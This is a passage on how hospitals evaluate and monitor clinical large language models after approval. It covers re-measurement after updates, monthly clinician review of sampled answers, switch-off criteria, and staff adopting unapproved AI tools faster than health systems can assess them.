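A model's performance can change after approval because its maker updates it, the hospital adopts a new report template, or users ask new kinds of questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* advises against recording an upgrade as a safety improvement until the hospital has repeated its own measurements. Routine monitoring could be as simple as two clinicians marking 100 random answers a month, with a separate channel for staff to report bad ones. At that rate, collecting the 3,000 answers needed to rule out a one-in-1,000 error rate would take two and a half years, and the model would have to stay unchanged throughout. The hospital should decide in advance what would make it switch the system off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for such arrangements but little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor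 or retire their models.

These stages take time, and staff may not wait. Rader and Brownstein observe in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (2026) that physicians are adopting generative AI faster than health systems can evaluate it. If approval takes a year, some doctors will paste reports into whatever tool is on their phone, with no local test, no monitoring and no agreement about where the text goes. A hospital may be safer with a quick benchmark screen, a test on a few hundred local questions and an early supervised pilot on one narrow task than with a thorough evaluation that its staff bypass.
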